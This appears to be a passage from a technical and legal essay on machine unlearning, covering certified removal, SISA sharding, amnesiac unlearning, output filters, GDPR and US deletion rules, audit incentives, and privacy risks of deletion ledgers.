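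*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids assumptions about the error's shape. The method first shrinks the model's weights if they exceed a set size. It then trains the model further on only the remaining data, limiting the size of each update and adding noise to the weights at every step. Because these steps never use the deleted records, each one blurs whatever trace of them the model still has. Once the total noise is enough for the chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the provider stops adding it and trains normally to restore the model's performance.

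Their definition differs from that of Guo and colleagues in one respect. It compares the unlearned model with one trained without the deleted data and then put through the same noisy procedure, instead of with an ordinary retrained model. This is reasonable because neither model can reveal much about the deleted records. But the certificate does not guarantee that the unlearned model is as good as a retrained one.

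The team tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, deleting a random 10% of the training images, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, the larger network needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy after unlearning, compared with 30 when retrained from scratch. The reduction was larger for lower targets, with 40% accuracy taking 10 passes instead of 18, but few companies would want a model with such low accuracy.

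They also unlearned only the last three layers of a larger image classifier whose other layers were trained on public data. The savings were small for a method whose main attraction is speed. Unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining did. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

Guo and Cao note that real deletion requests may come mostly from one country or concern one sensitive subject, whereas earlier methods assume that deleted records are a random sample. A model retrained without those records differs more from the original, so the provider has to add more noise. Guo and Cao's method replaces the single Newton step with several short ones, each kept within a region where the curvature estimate should be reliable.

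They tested it on small three-layer networks with deliberately uneven deletions. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 73.6, which is 3.2 points below the retrained model's 76.8. An earlier certified method lost 9.3 points. On handwritten digits, the losses were 1.4 and 4.2 points, respectively. The proof assumes that the error plus a penalty on large weights is convex at every point the method reaches. It also depends on bounds on the curvature, which the team estimated in practice. If an estimate is too low, the method adds too little noise and the certificate is wrong.

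Model size is the most serious obstacle. By the noise formula above, at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, every weight needs noise about 4.8 times as large as the distance $\Delta$. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is about 690 times $\Delta$ for 20,000 weights and about 150,000 times $\Delta$ for a billion. The noise will destroy a large model unless the unlearning method gets extremely close to the retrained model. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

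For a final linear layer, *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) offers a different guarantee, which limits how far one particular model's weights can be from the retrained ones at release, without retraining. In the toy case, the retrained model solves $4\theta = 20$, because four numbers remain and they add up to 20. Putting the model's weight of 6 into the equation gives 24, which is 4 too high, and dividing by 4 shows that the weight is off by 1. The real method does this for large sets of equations and allows for errors in the division. An auditor with the remaining data could check the result directly, which isn't possible for $\epsilon$. But the guarantee covers only closeness, and a model can be very close to the retrained one and still reveal the record, as in the example with the weight of 0.001.

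### Exact unlearning by splitting the data

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), avoids the need for noise by dividing the data into separate parts called shards and training one model on each. The models then vote on each answer. A record can affect only the model trained on its shard, so after a deletion the provider retrains only that model.

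With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining about a twentieth of the system. Slicing reduces this further. The provider adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model before each one. After a deletion, it restarts from the last copy saved before the record was added. If each stage trains on all the data added so far, this cuts the remaining work by about a third on average.

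The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. Eight requests spread at random over 20 shards will affect about seven of them, and 39 will affect about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once the number of requests handled together reaches about three times the number of shards. They used 20 shards with 50 slices each in these experiments:

| Data | Requests handled together | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
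|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet, a large set of varied photographs | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 percentage points |

On ImageNet, accuracy fell because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the images. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 percentage points, but SISA then protects only people whose data was added after pretraining.

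These results help explain why SISA is a poor fit for large language models. Such models get much of their ability from training on an enormous range of text, so twenty models trained on a twentieth each would probably be much weaker. The provider would also have to run all twenty for every answer. A person's details may appear on web pages spread over most of the shards, so one deletion request could mean retraining nearly everything. The provider also has to split the data before training begins, which rules the method out for existing models.

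Retraining is more practical when it is limited to small add-on modules. Xue and colleagues list several methods that retrain only these modules and keep a shared main model fixed. Such methods would suit a company that uses customers' chats only for fine-tuning.

### Requests that respond to the published model

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that SISA's guarantee holds only if people decide what to delete without regard to the models the provider has published. In practice, people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. For example, if security researchers show that an attack can identify certain people in the training data, those people are likely to ask first.

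Gupta and colleagues give an example in which each model is a lookup table that returns the correct answer for any record it was trained on and no answer for any other. Suppose there are 300 different records, with two copies of each, and the provider spreads the 600 copies at random over three shards. For about 200 of the records, the two copies land in different shards, so two of the three models return the correct answer and the majority vote is right. For the other 100 or so, both copies land in the same shard, so only one model returns the answer and the system gets it wrong.

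If people ask to delete exactly the records that the system gets right, SISA removes them as prescribed, but the system is then wrong about every remaining record. Full retraining would have spread the remaining copies at random again and got about two-thirds right. SISA's result is therefore easy to tell apart from that of retraining, even though SISA counts as exact unlearning when requests don't depend on the model.

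Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in real image classifiers with two and six shards. They guessed that each picture was in the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the pictures they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards became less accurate than the others more often than chance would explain. Adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped this attack but slightly reduced accuracy. They also proved that adding enough noise to the published answers restores a guarantee, but they concede that their theorem gives no useful numbers in most realistic settings.

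They say that convex methods such as that of Guo and colleagues already withstand deletion requests made in response to the published model, because these methods add noise after the request. That explanation does not quite fit the algorithm Guo and colleagues published, which draws its noise once, before the original training. Such requests could therefore depend on that noise. A provider relying on this defence should check whether its version draws the noise before training or after the request.

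*Forget Unlearning*, a 2022 paper, describes a problem that even perfect retraining does not solve. Suppose five users send 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and the users who sent 2 and 4 will leave if the published mean goes above 9. The mean is 10, so they leave, and the user who sent 30 also asks for deletion. The provider retrains on 6 and 8 and publishes 7. An observer who sees only the 7 but knows how those two users behave can work out that something had pushed the mean above 9. Without the 30, nobody would have left and the mean would have been 5. Retraining removed the direct influence of the 30, but not its effect on which other users' data remained.

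### Amnesiac unlearning

Amnesiac unlearning shows most clearly how a correct procedure can fail to remove influence. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, designed it for neural networks. During training, the provider records which examples were in each batch and how much the batch changed the weights. When someone asks for deletion, it subtracts the changes from every batch that contained their data:

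$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \sum_{b \,\in\, SB} \Delta\theta_b$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $SB$ is the list of affected batches, and $\Delta\theta_b$ is the change that batch $b$ made. This version also removes what the model learned from the other records in those batches. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a variant that subtracts only the changes computed on the deleted record.

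Neither version corrects the record's effect on later updates, as Graves and colleagues acknowledge, and the remaining error can be larger than the one the provider set out to correct. The model in the earlier example starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it receives. Given 30, 2 and 4, it moves to 15, then 8.5, then 6.25. Without the 30, it would have moved to 1 and then 2.5, so the 30 has left it 3.75 too high. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the full 15 that the 30 originally added and gives −8.75, which is 11.25 too low. This error is three times as large as the one before unlearning, because later training had already removed most of the 30's effect.

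Real networks take much smaller steps, so this example exaggerates the problem. Graves and colleagues say the difference stays fairly small when few batches are involved. In their experiments with ResNet-18, an image classifier, amnesiac unlearning protected the deleted data from two known attacks better than the alternatives they tried. This is useful evidence about those two attacks, but it doesn't rule out that a better attack could find more. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes the method as "an imperfect forgetting algorithm without guarantees".

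*Unrolling SGD* (2021) measures the error left by methods of this kind as the distance from a perfectly unlearned model. Finding that distance requires retraining, so the paper proposes an estimate that doesn't, and tests it on ResNet-18 with amnesiac unlearning. An auditor could ask for such an estimate alongside the proof of execution, although it is much weaker than a certificate.

In the example above, a proof of the kind Eisenhofer and colleagues built would confirm that the provider correctly calculated −8.75. A proof of retraining establishes that the deleted record had no part in producing the new weights, while a proof of amnesiac unlearning establishes only that the provider did the subtraction. A requester who receives a valid proof therefore needs to know which procedure it covers.

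### Unlearning in language models

None of the certified methods described here covers a whole large language model, and amnesiac unlearning doesn't suit one either. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) points out that the provider would have to decide before training to store the change to every weight at every step that might later need undoing. For a model with 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each, these changes would take up 14 gigabytes per step, or 140 terabytes for 10,000 steps. The paper proposes instead using the intermediate copies of the model that developers already save.

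Other methods for language models usually adjust the weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. Without a theorem guaranteeing removal, a provider can't conclude that the information is gone just because the answers have stopped. Later training may bring the answers back, and Song and colleagues found that this tended to happen faster in models with stronger internal traces of the forgotten facts.

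A model can retain a lot of information that its outputs don't show. In one CIFAR-10 run by Koloskova and colleagues, 30 noisy steps cut an image classifier's accuracy to almost zero. After about one pass of ordinary training, it was more accurate than a network that had started from scratch, so it must have kept much of what it had learned. The certificate limited how much of this could come from the deleted images. An uncertified language model that has stopped answering questions about someone comes with no such guarantee.

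Certified removal also covers later changes to the model, as long as nobody uses the deleted data again. Its limit applies to every test of the unlearned model, including one that trains the model further before looking for the record. A developer of an uncertified method can run a similar test by giving the unlearned model and a retrained one the same short course of further training, then comparing how well each predicts the deleted text. Some improvement in both is normal, since the new text may contain related facts. If the unlearned model improves much faster, the information was probably still there.

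Storing a model at lower precision can undo unlearning for a different reason. Providers often compress models by rounding the weights, sometimes to only 16 possible values (4 bits). If those values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are about 0.13 apart. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.45 to 0.42. Both numbers round to 0.47, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. This is most likely to happen with methods that make many tiny changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model. In the extreme case, every weight rounds to the same value as before unlearning, and the compressed file has the same hash as the compressed original.

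A provider that tests or proves unlearning on the full-precision model and then serves a compressed copy has checked the wrong model. It should run the tests on the compressed copy and log that copy's hash as the model in service. A proof of the whole process must also include the rounding used to compress the model.

### Why filtering answers is not removal

Filtering a model's answers leaves its weights unchanged, so the record influences them as much as before. For someone who mainly wants a chatbot to stop repeating their address, a filter may still be the quickest remedy, and it does not damage the model.

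A perfect filter could count as unlearning if the definition compared only published answers. Gupta and colleagues apply their definition to the models themselves, and note that this is stricter than applying it to what the provider publishes. Even to meet the weaker definition, a filter would have to make every answer match that of a retrained model, including answers that the record affected without being mentioned in them. A filter that only searches for a name or phone number would miss those answers.

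Filters also fail in ways that removal does not. A user may get around one by asking for the address in another language or one digit at a time. An engineer can switch it off by mistake. The provider has to keep some description of the forbidden information for the filter to recognise, which is awkward if the person asked for that information to be erased. And if a customer downloads the weights or fine-tunes a copy, the filter stays on the provider's server.

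## What deletion law requires, and whether a permanent ledger is lawful

A regulator may accept a filter even though it leaves a record's influence in the weights. The GDPR does not mention unlearning. It requires a provider to erase personal data in certain cases and, separately, to be able to show that it has complied. A ledger helps mainly with showing compliance.

### The duty to erase and the duty to show it

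The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. According to its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), Article 17 of the GDPR lets a requester demand erasure on six grounds, such as when the provider no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. The provider can refuse on five grounds, including freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data, and the defence of legal claims.

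Article 12 requires a provider that refuses a deletion request to give its reasons and tell the requester that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. Article 5(2) requires the provider to show that it follows the GDPR's basic principles.

A ledger suits Article 12 well, because a provider can record the dates of the request and the reply, any extension, and the reasons for a refusal. Many organisations do this badly. In 2025, 32 authorities questioned organisations about erasure and received 764 replies. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and 17 reported missing, incomplete or outdated procedures. Some organisations could not say how many requests they had rejected. The sample was not random, and most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so the results may not describe companies that handle thousands.

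The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Its examples of good practice include software that automatically generates a record as proof of deletion. This is reasonable for a database, where the program that erases the row can also write the entry, but an entry about a model has no such link to the unlearning it describes.

Backups give a provider another reason to keep a ledger. If the provider restores last month's backup after a ransomware attack, the records it has erased since then come back. The EDPB therefore expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to restored systems. The same problem arises when engineers return to an old checkpoint of a model. But to reapply a request, the provider has to know whose data it concerned, so a ledger kept for this purpose must itself be linkable to a person.

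### When a model itself holds personal data

Whether erasure extends to a trained model depends first on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators must assess models trained on personal data case by case and cannot treat them all as anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or obtaining their data through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

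Whether a model holds personal data is a different question from whether a record influenced it. The toy model of 10 depends on the number 30, but nobody could recover 30 from it without knowing the other numbers. Such a model would probably count as anonymous, in which case Article 17 would not apply to it. The legal test can also be stricter than exact unlearning. A model perfectly retrained without someone's chats still holds personal data if it gives out their phone number, learned from a friend's chat.

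A provider that says its model is anonymous needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to extract training data. A ledger could permanently record the date and content of those test reports, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

The provider's position is worse if it trained on the data unlawfully. Velli (2024) notes that people can then request erasure, and that a regulator can order it on its own initiative, although erasing data from a model may be technically complex. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, regulators may order a company to erase all or part of a dataset or to retrain the model. In severe cases, according to the law firm William Fry, they may order the whole model destroyed. A ledger entry reading "request completed" would not be a defence to any of these orders.

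For lawful training, regulators currently accept less. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July, concedes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If a model's answers include sensitive data, such as health information, that the developer collected from the web by accident, the draft advises the developer to stop this immediately, for example with a stronger output filter. In the longer term, the developer should consider unlearning if necessary. The EDPB adds that unlearning might one day replace filters or retraining if it can guarantee deletion.

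A provider that relies on a filter should therefore record "filtered" in its ledger, not "unlearned". It must also delete the sensitive data from its datasets and record that deletion in a separate entry.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would require developers to remove sensitive data they find in a dataset or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) described the package in July as still a proposal. If it passes in this form, a developer that filtered the data instead of removing it would need evidence of how much effort removal would have taken. A ledger entry that records only the outcome would not provide that evidence.

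### Destroyed models and California's deletion platform

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to destroy models outright. Lin and colleagues cite one of these companies, the photo storage firm Everalbum, as a business that kept personal data after people asked it to delete them. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos within 90 days.

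The FTC required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, as proof of deletion. It did not ask for a hash, a test or a cryptographic proof. Its 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, also required a sworn statement. Rite Aid had to tell other companies that had received its images to delete them, and demand written confirmation that they had done so.

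A sworn statement and a ledger entry both rely on the company's word, but a named person risks prosecution if the sworn statement is false. A ledger could make the statement more precise by recording the hash of each model the company says it destroyed, though it could not show that no copy survived.

California has more detailed rules on record-keeping. Its privacy regulations require businesses to keep records of consumer requests and their responses for at least 24 months, and expressly allow them to use a log. A deletion ledger would almost automatically satisfy this rule. But the state's privacy statute allows a business to keep a "confidential" record of deletion requests, so a public ledger that identified requesters would be hard to justify.

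California also runs something close to a deletion ledger. Under the Delete Act, residents can use one state platform to ask every registered data broker (a company that sells data about people it has no direct relationship with) to delete their data. The platform opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days. A broker downloads lists of hashed identifiers, such as hashed email addresses. It then hashes its own records in the same way, looks for matches, and reports whether it deleted a record, found none, claimed an exemption, or only stopped selling the data.

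Because the request goes to the state first, a broker cannot plausibly deny that the request exists. The reported result is still the broker's own claim, and the independent audits that the law requires every three years don't start until 2028. A broker that fails to delete data faces a fine of $200 per request per day.

These duties may also apply to models. Since January 2025, California's definition of personal information has covered AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", and the Delete Act uses the same definition. A broker whose model can produce a requester's home address might therefore have to change the model as well as its database. As in the EDPB's opinion, the test is what people can get out of the model, so a ledger entry recording that a row was erased would not show whether the model passes.

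### How fines and audits affect a provider's choices

Few of these duties will change a provider's behaviour if the provider never expects to be caught. Lin and colleagues, who model unlearning audits as a game between a provider and an auditor, report that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine.

The provider chooses $\epsilon$, the bound from certified removal, where a smaller value means more thorough unlearning but a less accurate model. The auditor chooses the number of tests, $m$, and pays for each one. If the model fails even one test, the provider pays a fine and must redo the unlearning to a required standard. Lin and colleagues give the probability of failure as

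$$1-\xi^{m}e^{-m\epsilon}$$

where $\xi$ is a number close to 1 that allows for testing errors. Their main analysis sets it to exactly 1. With $\epsilon = 0.14$ and seven tests, the probability is then about 62%.

Higher fines and more tests both lead the provider to unlearn more thoroughly, but with diminishing returns, because each further reduction in $\epsilon$ lowers accuracy by more than the last. In the simulations, raising the fine made little difference once it exceeded about twice the cost of a test.

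Lin and colleagues find that an auditor may do best to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase, a result they call the unlearning audit paradox. When people delete more data, thorough unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the provider chooses a larger $\epsilon$ and unlearns less thoroughly. Poorer unlearning is easier to detect, so the auditor can spend less on tests.

However, the effect is very small. The table below shows the solutions to their equations with the settings from their experiment, in which the fine is 20 times the cost of a test and the required $\epsilon$ is 0.1. They estimated the loss of accuracy from a handwriting classifier with 7,850 weights.

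| Share of training data deleted | Provider's choice of $\epsilon$ | Number of tests | Probability of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 20% | 0.175 | 7.2 | 71% |

Between 5% and 20%, the auditor saves about a fifth of one test on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that the paradox is consistent with China's 2025 decision to require less frequent audits, but at these settings the paradox would be a weak reason for that decision.

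They also find that auditors do better to announce the number of tests in advance, although regulators often keep it secret. Announcing it lets the auditor influence the provider's choice, which always raises the auditor's overall payoff, a combination of fines, costs and concern for privacy. But an auditor that cares much more about revenue than about privacy will announce fewer tests, and the provider will unlearn less thoroughly.

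The detection formula is too optimistic to guide a real audit. Under the definition of certified removal, a test that wrongly flags 5% of properly retrained models can flag at most about 5.8% of models with $\epsilon = 0.14$, but the formula gives 13% for a single test. Failing a provider whenever any one test flags its model also punishes honest providers. If seven independent tests each had a 5% false alarm rate, 30% of providers that had retrained properly would fail. In the first row of the table, the provider does better than the required standard and still has a 40% chance of a fine.

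The model requires the auditor to know what share of the data people asked to delete, and a provider might understate it. A ledger of requests, with receipts held by the requesters, would make that figure much harder to falsify.

### When the ledger is itself personal data

An entry that names a requester is personal data, so the requester could ask the provider to erase the record of the erasure. The provider might refuse, arguing that it needs the entry to defend itself against a legal claim. That argument holds only while a claim is possible, so it rarely justifies keeping the entry permanently.

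The EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026; draft 2025) cover records that are hard to remove. The EDPB says that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR. A provider cannot assume that it may keep data for as long as the blockchain exists, and it may have to delete the entire chain if it did not plan for erasure. The web scraping draft, which the EDPB adopted on the same day, is more lenient about data that developers cannot easily remove from a model. A provider should not expect the same leniency for its ledger, because it could have used an ordinary database.

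Hashing alone does not solve the problem. The EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data, and considers a plain hash generally insufficient protection on a public blockchain. For short items such as phone numbers, anyone can try every possibility. The EDPB's main advice is to keep personal data off the chain. If the provider must record something there, it discusses these methods:

| Method | What stays on the ledger | What the provider destroys later | Limit |
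|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The encrypted data | The key | Somebody may have copied the key, or may eventually break the encryption |
| Salted or keyed hash | A hash made with a long random value or a secret key | The random value or key, and the original data | The same, and a poorly chosen random value can give the data away |
| Commitment | A commitment that reveals nothing about the data | The data and the random value used to make it | Nobody without a copy of both can check the entry |

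Elsewhere in the guidelines, the EDPB advises against recording even encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain. The warning does not cover cryptographic commitments, probably because the best ones keep the data hidden however powerful computers become.

One such commitment uses the same formula as the chameleon hash, with a random number $r$, but no one is allowed to know the secret key. Every possible value of the data has some $r$ that produces the same commitment, so once $r$ is deleted, the commitment could correspond to any of those values.

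Destroying $r$ protects the requester but also destroys the provider's evidence. One solution is for both to keep a copy. The provider destroys its copy when the period for legal claims ends. The requester keeps theirs for as long as they like, so they could still prove years later that they had made the request.

Whether the remaining entry is then anonymous depends on who holds it. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identifying the person must be insignificant, taking into account information the organisation could reasonably get from others. The EDPB warns that this chance usually grows over time, and that anonymous data can become personal again. A provider with a permanent ledger would therefore have to keep reassessing entries it cannot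 remove.

Other parts of an entry can identify people too. In AuditableLLM, requesters can sign their requests. The public key that verifies a signature can identify its owner, and the EDPB's blockchain guidelines apply retention limits to such keys and to whatever people signed with them. An entry that hid the request but showed the signature would not be anonymous. An exact time might also identify someone who had announced that afternoon that they were deleting their account.

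In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) says it declined requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. It did add zero-knowledge proofs to the techniques that may help, if the organisation tests them carefully and combines them with other safeguards.

The GDPR applies to a blockchain that a single company controls, but part of the blockchain guidelines does not. An easier option for such a company is to start a new ledger each year, publish only the final hash, and destroy the whole ledger once claims from that year have expired. Until then, the published hash would reveal any change to the ledger. There is no comparable option for a ledger that many organisations copy in full, because every one of them would have to delete its copy.

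### How a list of deletions can reveal what was deleted

Even a ledger with no personal data in it can help someone work out what a requester deleted. Suppose a provider publishes the toy model before and after a deletion, and the ledger shows that it removed exactly one of five records in between. The mean fell from 10 to 5. The five original numbers added up to 50 and the remaining four add up to 20, so the deleted number was 30. In general, with $n$ records before the deletion,

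$$x = n\,\bar{x}_{\text{before}} - (n-1)\,\bar{x}_{\text{after}}$$

The calculation works so well because the provider unlearned the record exactly. Someone who saw only one of the two models could not have done the calculation.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues showed in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) that a similar calculation recovers deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models. In the notation used earlier for the Newton step, the change in the weights satisfies

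$$H(w^- - w^*) = (w^{*\top}x - y)\,x$$

where $x$ is the deleted record, $y$ is its correct answer and $H$ is the curvature. The right-hand side is the record itself multiplied by a single number, the model's error on it. An attacker can estimate $H$ from similar public data, multiply it by the change in the weights, and read off the record up to its scale. Most such models include a constant term, which has the value 1 in every record, and this fixes the scale.

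Large neural networks are harder to attack this way, but comparing the models before and after unlearning still reveals some information. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the outputs of classifiers before and after unlearning to infer whether a particular record had been in the training data. In several cases this worked better than an ordinary membership inference test on the original model. The improvement was largest for models that had memorised little, where ordinary tests do badly. A person whose record was hard to detect could therefore expose it by asking for its deletion.

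A ledger makes the attack easier because the attacker can see from it which two versions to compare and how many records changed between them. Providers can reduce the risk by handling requests in batches. If the provider had removed 2 and 30 together, the mean of the remaining numbers would be 6, and the attacker would learn only that the deleted numbers added up to 32. The GDPR's one-month deadline gives providers some time to collect requests into a batch. They could then record one ledger entry per batch of model updates and keep individual receipts off the ledger. Chen and colleagues also found that publishing only the model's chosen label, without its confidence in each possible label, was an effective defence, as was training with differential privacy.

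### A definition under which almost nothing remains

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define deletion for a whole organisation instead of one model. They compare two worlds. In the real one, a person gives the organisation data and later has them deleted. In the ideal one, that person never contacts the organisation. Everything the organisation holds at the end, together with everything the rest of the world has seen of it, should look almost the same in both:

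$$\Delta\Big((\text{state}, \text{view})_{\text{real}},\ (\text{state}, \text{view})_{\text{ideal}}\Big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here "state" is what the organisation stores, "view" is what outsiders have seen, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in probability that any test could find between the two worlds. $\Delta$ ranges from 0, when the worlds are identical, to 1, when a test can always tell them apart.

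The definition covers easily overlooked traces, such as a gap in a database where a deleted row was stored. Garg and colleagues therefore use data structures whose layout depends only on their present contents. The definition also covers what outsiders can learn by comparing models from before and after a deletion. A provider that published 10 before the deletion and 5 afterwards fails the definition, because in the ideal world outsiders would never have seen the 10. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) proved that variants of the definition rule out attacks that identify or reconstruct deleted records.

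An ordinary deletion ledger fails the test completely. It has one more entry in the real world than in the ideal one, so anyone who knows how many other people made requests can tell the two worlds apart. Hiding the entry's contents with a commitment does not help, because the entry can still be counted.

A provider could get around this by adding a fixed number of entries every day, say 1,000, and filling the unused places with random values. Once it had destroyed the random numbers behind the real commitments, nobody could tell those commitments from the filler. The requester's receipt would not count against the provider, since the requester holds it. But the provider would have to estimate in advance how many requests it would get on its busiest day, and the public could no longer see how many requests it receives.

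Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, consider the original definition too strict because it would rule out an ordinary discussion forum, where other users read a post before its author deletes it. They propose that an organisation may use the data freely until the deletion, but that what it stores afterwards must be something it could have arrived at without the person's data, given its dealings with everyone else. They show that a provider can meet this standard by publishing a series of models with differential privacy that covers the whole series. A permanent entry about the requester would still be a problem, because it remains in the provider's storage after the deletion.

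Neither definition allows for the exceptions in Article 17. A provider that keeps a request on file in case of a lawsuit fails both, but may be complying with the GDPR.
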